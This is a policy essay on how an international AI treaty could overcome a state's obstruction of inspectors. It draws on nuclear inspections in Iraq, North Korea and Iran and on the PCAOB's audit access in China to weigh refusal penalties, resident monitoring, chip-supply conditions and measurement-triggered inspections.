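A state could leave an AI treaty, or switch off the monitoring equipment in its data centers, about as easily as Iran stopped inspections. But the inspectors' knowledge would go out of date much faster. The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month and has now gone a year and a half without seeing Iran's. In 18 months, the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could do about 470 training runs at the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, or use the same compute to train one much larger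 model.

### The host state's reasons

Governments usually defend obstruction by appealing to sovereignty. In April 1994 UNSCOM and the IAEA promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about its "sovereignty, independence, security and dignity". Iraq had some reason to feel that it had never freely agreed to inspections, since it accepted them after losing a war. The argument is less convincing from a state that used its sovereignty to accept inspectors by voluntarily signing a treaty, as North Korea and Iran did and as the members of an AI treaty presumably would.

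The fear of spies is harder to dismiss. A later report that American intelligence had eavesdropped through UN inspection teams makes Iraq's suspicion of the teams look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that Ritter was a spy. North Korea, which had never signed a peace treaty with the United States, made a similar complaint when the IAEA used American satellite images. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it couldn't ignore what it knew. That is a good answer, since inspectors who refused all foreign intelligence would miss most hidden sites, but the host still has to accept that its enemy helps choose where they look.

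Iran's experience gives governments an even stronger reason to be wary. The June 2025 attacks hit seven declared plants that held nuclear material, and began the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. A month earlier, two inspectors had carried pages about the interior of Fordow out of the country. There is no evidence that those pages or the agency's other information helped the attackers. But any government watching might conclude that it is dangerous to tell an international body where its most valuable facilities are. Eslami says Iran built underground because it expected to be attacked.

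The same worry would apply to an AI treaty that required a register of data centers. Listing the address of a large data center reveals little, because the building is visible from space, but a list of small clusters would reveal much more to an attacker.

A state with these fears may also be committing a real violation. Saddam Hussein had reason to distrust the inspectors, but in the early 1990s he was also hiding a biological weapons programme. By 2003, after more than a decade of obstruction, many governments assumed that he was still hiding weapons. After the invasion, search teams found none of the stockpiles that Washington had described. Members of an AI treaty could make the same mistake if the treaty automatically treated obstruction as proof of guilt.

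## What makes obstruction costly or ineffective

China kept American audit inspectors out for more than a decade, then let them in after the US government made Chinese companies' access to American investors' money depend on the inspections. This happened without a war or an order from the Security Council. An AI treaty would also have to deal with great powers that nobody can force to admit inspectors.

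### How China came to admit American audit inspectors

A company that sells shares in the United States needs an accounting firm to audit its books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), inspects those firms and reads their work papers to judge whether they checked the books properly. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities had long obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 26 August.

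China had legal grounds for refusing. Its laws require companies to keep records of business done in China inside the country, and its rules on state secrets limit foreign access to audit papers, as The Accountant explains.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Congress passed in 2020, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. After three such findings in a row, the SEC would ban trading in the shares of companies that used those auditors. The PCAOB didn't have to show that anyone had falsified accounts, and the United States could impose the ban without China's help.

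The board made its first finding against China in 2021, so a ban could follow the finding for 2023. In *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act Disclosure* (2021), the SEC set out how it would identify the companies affected. Identified companies had to document that no government body in the auditor's jurisdiction owned or controlled them, and the foreign companies among them also had to disclose their audit arrangements. More than 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings, according to *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection* (Xie, Zhu and Li, 2022).

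China began to make concessions before it signed an agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, and the Chinese securities regulator started helping with its document requests in April. On 26 August the two sides signed a protocol that gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. The protocol also allowed it to see complete work papers, keep the information it needed, and question everyone involved in an audit.

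The board then tested whether China would keep its word. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. The inspectors deliberately picked the kinds of audits China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They expanded the inspection from five audits to eight, one of which they added because a firm disclosed new information on the first day. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, China withheld and redacted nothing and met both deadlines for transferring documents. The board withdrew its 2021 findings that day.

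AI inspectors could copy this test by going first to the sites the host was most reluctant to open, because a host that cooperates only at easy sites would pass an ordinary trial.

In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their work, but this didn't mean the companies' accounts were false. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said such results were typical of first inspections around the world.

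The board then fined two PwC affiliates a total of $7 million in November 2023 (Nicodemus, 2025). In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm that had worked for Luckin Coffee (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*, 2025).

### Whether the access has lasted

The threat of a trading ban continued after the first inspections. The PCAOB reassesses its access every year, and Congress has cut the time before a ban from three years to two. According to CCH, China had to keep granting full access in 2023 and beyond to avoid a ban.

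In a July 2025 letter on a U.S. Senate (2025) website, Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott complained that the PCAOB's agreement with China lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. They don't name an inspection in which this happened, and the PCAOB's account of 2022 contradicts them for that year, though the board was judging its own agreement. Xie and colleagues also report that about ten Chinese officials joined the Hong Kong inspection, which may have made the auditors' staff less willing to talk.

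SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes a suspicion that China may be gaming the agreement.

The inspections have continued, though. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards. Access has therefore lasted four years, but how complete it still is remains disputed.

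The United States nearly gave up its own access. In mid-2025 Republican lawmakers tried and failed to abolish the PCAOB, as CFO Dive reports. Williams had warned that the board's agreements with foreign governments wouldn't pass to the SEC and could take years to renegotiate, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair fights proposal to shut down audit regulator*. An AI treaty should let a successor body inherit the inspectors' rights, so that a reorganisation in the inspecting country doesn't let the host state reopen the dispute over access.

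### Why the pressure worked

The obstructing side wanted something that the inspecting side controlled. China could keep its auditors' papers secret, but it couldn't make American exchanges trade its companies' shares. In simplified form, a government that cares only about costs will admit inspectors if:

chance that the threat is carried out × loss if it is > cost of letting inspectors in

A government that sees a 30% chance of a ban costing it $100 billion should accept inspections that cost it less than $30 billion. The American law made the threat believable because repeated findings would trigger a ban without a new vote in Congress. It also gave China time to negotiate and a way to end the threat by cooperating.

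The host state probably lost little by giving in. Most audit papers contain few national secrets, and a company with serious ones could have stopped selling shares in the United States. An AI lab's code and weights are worth far more to a rival than audit papers, so a host would have to lose more by refusing inspection. Pressure is also weakest against a guilty state, because inspectors would expose its violations.

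China gave full access about two years after the law passed, having refused for more than a decade, so the threat is the most likely reason it changed course. The PCAOB also credits the law, but it had good reason to praise Congress, which could abolish it. China may have had other motives, such as wanting better audits. This is also only one case, so it is limited evidence that such threats work in general.

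### Treating refusal as a violation

The audit law penalised refusal even without proof of fraud. An AI treaty could likewise make it a violation to keep inspectors out past a deadline, whatever they might have found. Without such a rule, a state with a secret training run would be better off refusing an inspection than admitting inspectors who would discover it.

Somebody then has to declare the violation and respond to it. The nuclear cases suggest that responding is much harder than declaring, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself or an ally. Governments can avoid the veto by imposing penalties under their own laws, as the United States could with the trading ban. But they may decide that they need the refusing state's trade or military protection too much to do so.

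Penalizing refusal also risks punishing a state that has a legitimate secret. Suppose inspectors ask to enter 100 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rules. Eight of the violators refuse, but so do 18 of the 90 honest sites, because they also do military work. Only 8 of the 26 refusals (31%) come from violators, so treating refusal as proof of guilt would wrongly condemn more than twice as many sites as it caught.

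Now suppose the inspectors offer a narrower check, such as repeating some of the computing work on a trusted cluster, to the sites that refused. If nine in ten of the honest sites accept but only a quarter of the violators do, about two honest sites and six violators still refuse, and violators make up 77% of the remaining refusals. A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence of a violation after the host has turned down an alternative that an honest state could accept.

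It makes sense to penalize a state for refusing an inspection without treating the refusal alone as proof of a violation. The state could immediately lose a benefit, such as its next delivery of chips, but inspectors would conclude that it had trained a forbidden model only if other evidence supported this or the state had rejected every reasonable alternative. An honest state that refused in order to protect a secret would still be penalized, but it would know the penalty in advance and could end it by cooperating.

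### Access that needs no new permission

Chinese officials had to help with many steps of the 2022 inspections, including handing over documents and arranging for witnesses to appear, so they could have stopped much of the work by doing nothing. With resident inspectors and permanent monitoring equipment, the host agrees once, and access continues until the host acts to end it. For example, the host can't hold up an inspection by delaying a visa if the inspector already lives beside the data center.

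American inspectors spent thirteen years at Votkinsk, which is good evidence that resident inspection can work between great powers, though they watched only one factory and the Soviet Union had the same right in return. A resident team can do little once a government wants it gone, as Iraq showed when it expelled American inspectors in 1997.

Remote monitoring has the same weakness, because a host can cut the connection and blame a technical fault. A treaty could require the chips to stop if the signal was missing for more than, say, 24 hours. MIRI's draft treaty already takes this approach with chips whose work nobody can verify. A small state might comply, but if the United States or China kept its chips running, the inspectorate would know about the refusal within a day and have no means of switching them off. An ally of either could expect its protector to accept the excuse of a technical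 fault.

### Inspections triggered by measurements

A challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another, which governments are reluctant to do. A treaty could instead require an inspection of any declared data center where a measurement crossed a set limit, for example if more than 10% of a month's computing work was unexplained. Member states would agree on the limits in advance, and the inspectorate's technical staff would apply them without a vote.

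The PCAOB offers some support for this approach. It chose which accounting firms to inspect in China and Hong Kong by the same risk-based method it uses elsewhere, so no rival company or government had to make an accusation. The IAEA's work in North Korea is closer to what an AI inspectorate would do. Its plutonium samples gave it a strong case that didn't depend on American intelligence, but the inspectors still didn't get access.

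The limits would be hard to set. If 200 data centers reported every month and honest ones crossed the limit 1% of the time, inspectors would make about 24 needless visits a year, more than the 20 challenge inspections that MIRI's draft allows against a country. A higher limit would mean fewer visits but let violators hide more computation. The imaginary data center with 20,000 chips could do about 2 × 10^25 operations a month, so a violator there could stay below a 10% limit and still do two training runs at the draft's upper limit each month.

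Inspectors could catch some of these violators by averaging the readings over a year. If honest errors are random and independent from month to month, averaging 12 readings cuts the typical error by a factor of about 3.5, so a persistent gap of 9% would stand out. Averaging wouldn't help if the inspectors were wrong about the chips' speed, because the same error would recur every month.

A great power could easily avoid these triggers by insisting that its military data centers be exempt from measurement, or by disputing the method whenever a reading was inconvenient. An ally could also dispute the method if the great power's experts supported its explanation. The treaty would therefore have to specify the calculation in advance and require inspections to go ahead while the experts argued.

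### Satellites and sales records

Governments with satellites can look for the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment of an undeclared data center without the host state's permission, and then share the images with inspectors. As in North Korea and Iran, the images would show inspectors where to ask for access, but not what was happening inside.

Inspectors can use sales records to estimate how many chips are missing. Suppose manufacturers have shipped a million chips to a country. The country declares 930,000 and proves that it has scrapped 30,000, which leaves 40,000 unexplained. Even if the records are off by as much as 20,000, at least 20,000 chips are still missing, enough for two hidden clusters of 10,000. This estimate leaves out chips that smugglers bought through another country, so inspectors would also need records from nearby countries.

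Governments would have to require the chip makers and distributors based in their countries to share these records. The SEC similarly demanded information about ownership and auditors directly from companies on American exchanges, so it didn't have to wait for Chinese officials to provide it. But the SEC still couldn't see the audit papers, and outside records couldn't replace them. In the same way, inspectors couldn't learn from a complete list of a lab's chips whether its managers had skipped a safety test.

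Satellites and sales records are a good way to detect large hidden clusters, but a poor substitute for entering a lab. They work badly against a great power that makes its own chips and can falsify the factory's records. They can also fail against an ally, because the intelligence service with the best satellite images may decide not to share them.

### Making chips and markets depend on inspection

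Advanced chips are probably the closest equivalent in AI to a listing on an American stock exchange. A few companies make them, and almost every frontier developer wants more. The governments that control the supply could allow each delivery only after inspectors confirmed that they had full access. As in the audit case, these governments could act under their own laws, and the host would know that it could restart deliveries by granting full access.

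The audit law's timetable would be far too slow, since a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete hundreds of large training runs in the two years before a trading ban. Chip suppliers could instead deliver in quarterly instalments and withhold the next one if the host obstructed inspectors. The host would still keep the chips it had already received, so this threat would do more to limit future projects than to stop one already under way.

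Governments could also withhold access to their markets. The European Commission can already take an AI model off the European market if its developer breaks the rules. A new law could extend this power to developers whose host state refused inspectors. The developer would suffer for its government's decision, as Chinese companies would have under the audit law, but it would also have a strong reason to ask its government to reverse it. The threat would have little effect on a military lab that sells nothing abroad.

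The evidence for market pressure is much better than for chip pressure, because no state has yet admitted AI inspectors in return for chips. Both kinds of pressure also hurt the countries that apply them, because their chip makers lose sales and their businesses lose AI services they rely on. A great power can retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals during its trade dispute with the United States. An ally can hope for an exemption, or for chips from its protector.

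### Two host states compared

Consider a country that imports all its advanced chips and another that makes its own. Both refuse to let inspectors into a data center.

| Device | Host that imports chips | Host that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal as a violation | Suppliers can stop the next delivery | Other states need a different penalty and must be willing to face retaliation |
| Permanent monitoring | Suppliers can demand it before they sell any chips | The host has to agree, probably in exchange for the same access abroad |
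| Measured anomalies | Inspectors can compare declared chips with foreign sales | The total number of chips depends on the host's own records |
| Satellites and sales records | Most of the records are outside the host's control | Satellites can find factories and large data centers, but the host controls most records |
| Conditional chips and markets | Both threats are available | The chip threat fails unless its factories need foreign equipment |

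Suppose the importer has 100,000 chips and has ordered another 25,000 for each quarter of the coming year. If it refuses inspectors before the first delivery, it will end the year with 100,000 chips instead of the planned 200,000. That would be a serious loss for a country that wanted to build a large AI industry, but it would matter much less to a government that needed only one dangerous model and already had enough chips to train it. Suppliers should therefore insist on resident inspectors and monitoring equipment before they deliver the first chips, when the importer has the most to lose by refusing.

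The importer could still keep its supplies if its supplier was also its ally. An exporting government that needed the importer's military bases or oil might keep approving deliveries and describe the refusal of inspection as a misunderstanding. This would be harder if the inspectorate published its findings and the export law stopped deliveries automatically, but the exporting government could change that law.

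If a country makes its own chips, other states would have to find something else it wants. Its factories might need foreign machines and spare parts, although cutting these off would take time to reduce production and would encourage the country to make its own. Its AI companies might want foreign customers. If it needed neither foreign equipment nor foreign customers, violating a treaty might harm little beyond its reputation.

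The United States and China each fall somewhere between these two cases. American companies design many of the best chips but rely heavily on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. If the United States refused inspectors, Taiwan would be very unlikely to cut off its supply, because Taiwan depends on American military support. China makes some of its own chips, so a threat to withhold foreign ones has less effect on it than on a country that makes none, and the effect will shrink as its factories improve.

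Access to their own labs may be the most useful thing the two countries can offer each other. If China shut out American inspectors, the United States could suspend Chinese inspections until they returned. This would be easy and wouldn't require help from a third country. But it would deter China only while China valued what its inspectors learned in America more than it valued hiding its own work, and the same applies to the United States. A government close to a decisive lead might gladly give up its inspections abroad to get foreign inspectors out of its own labs.
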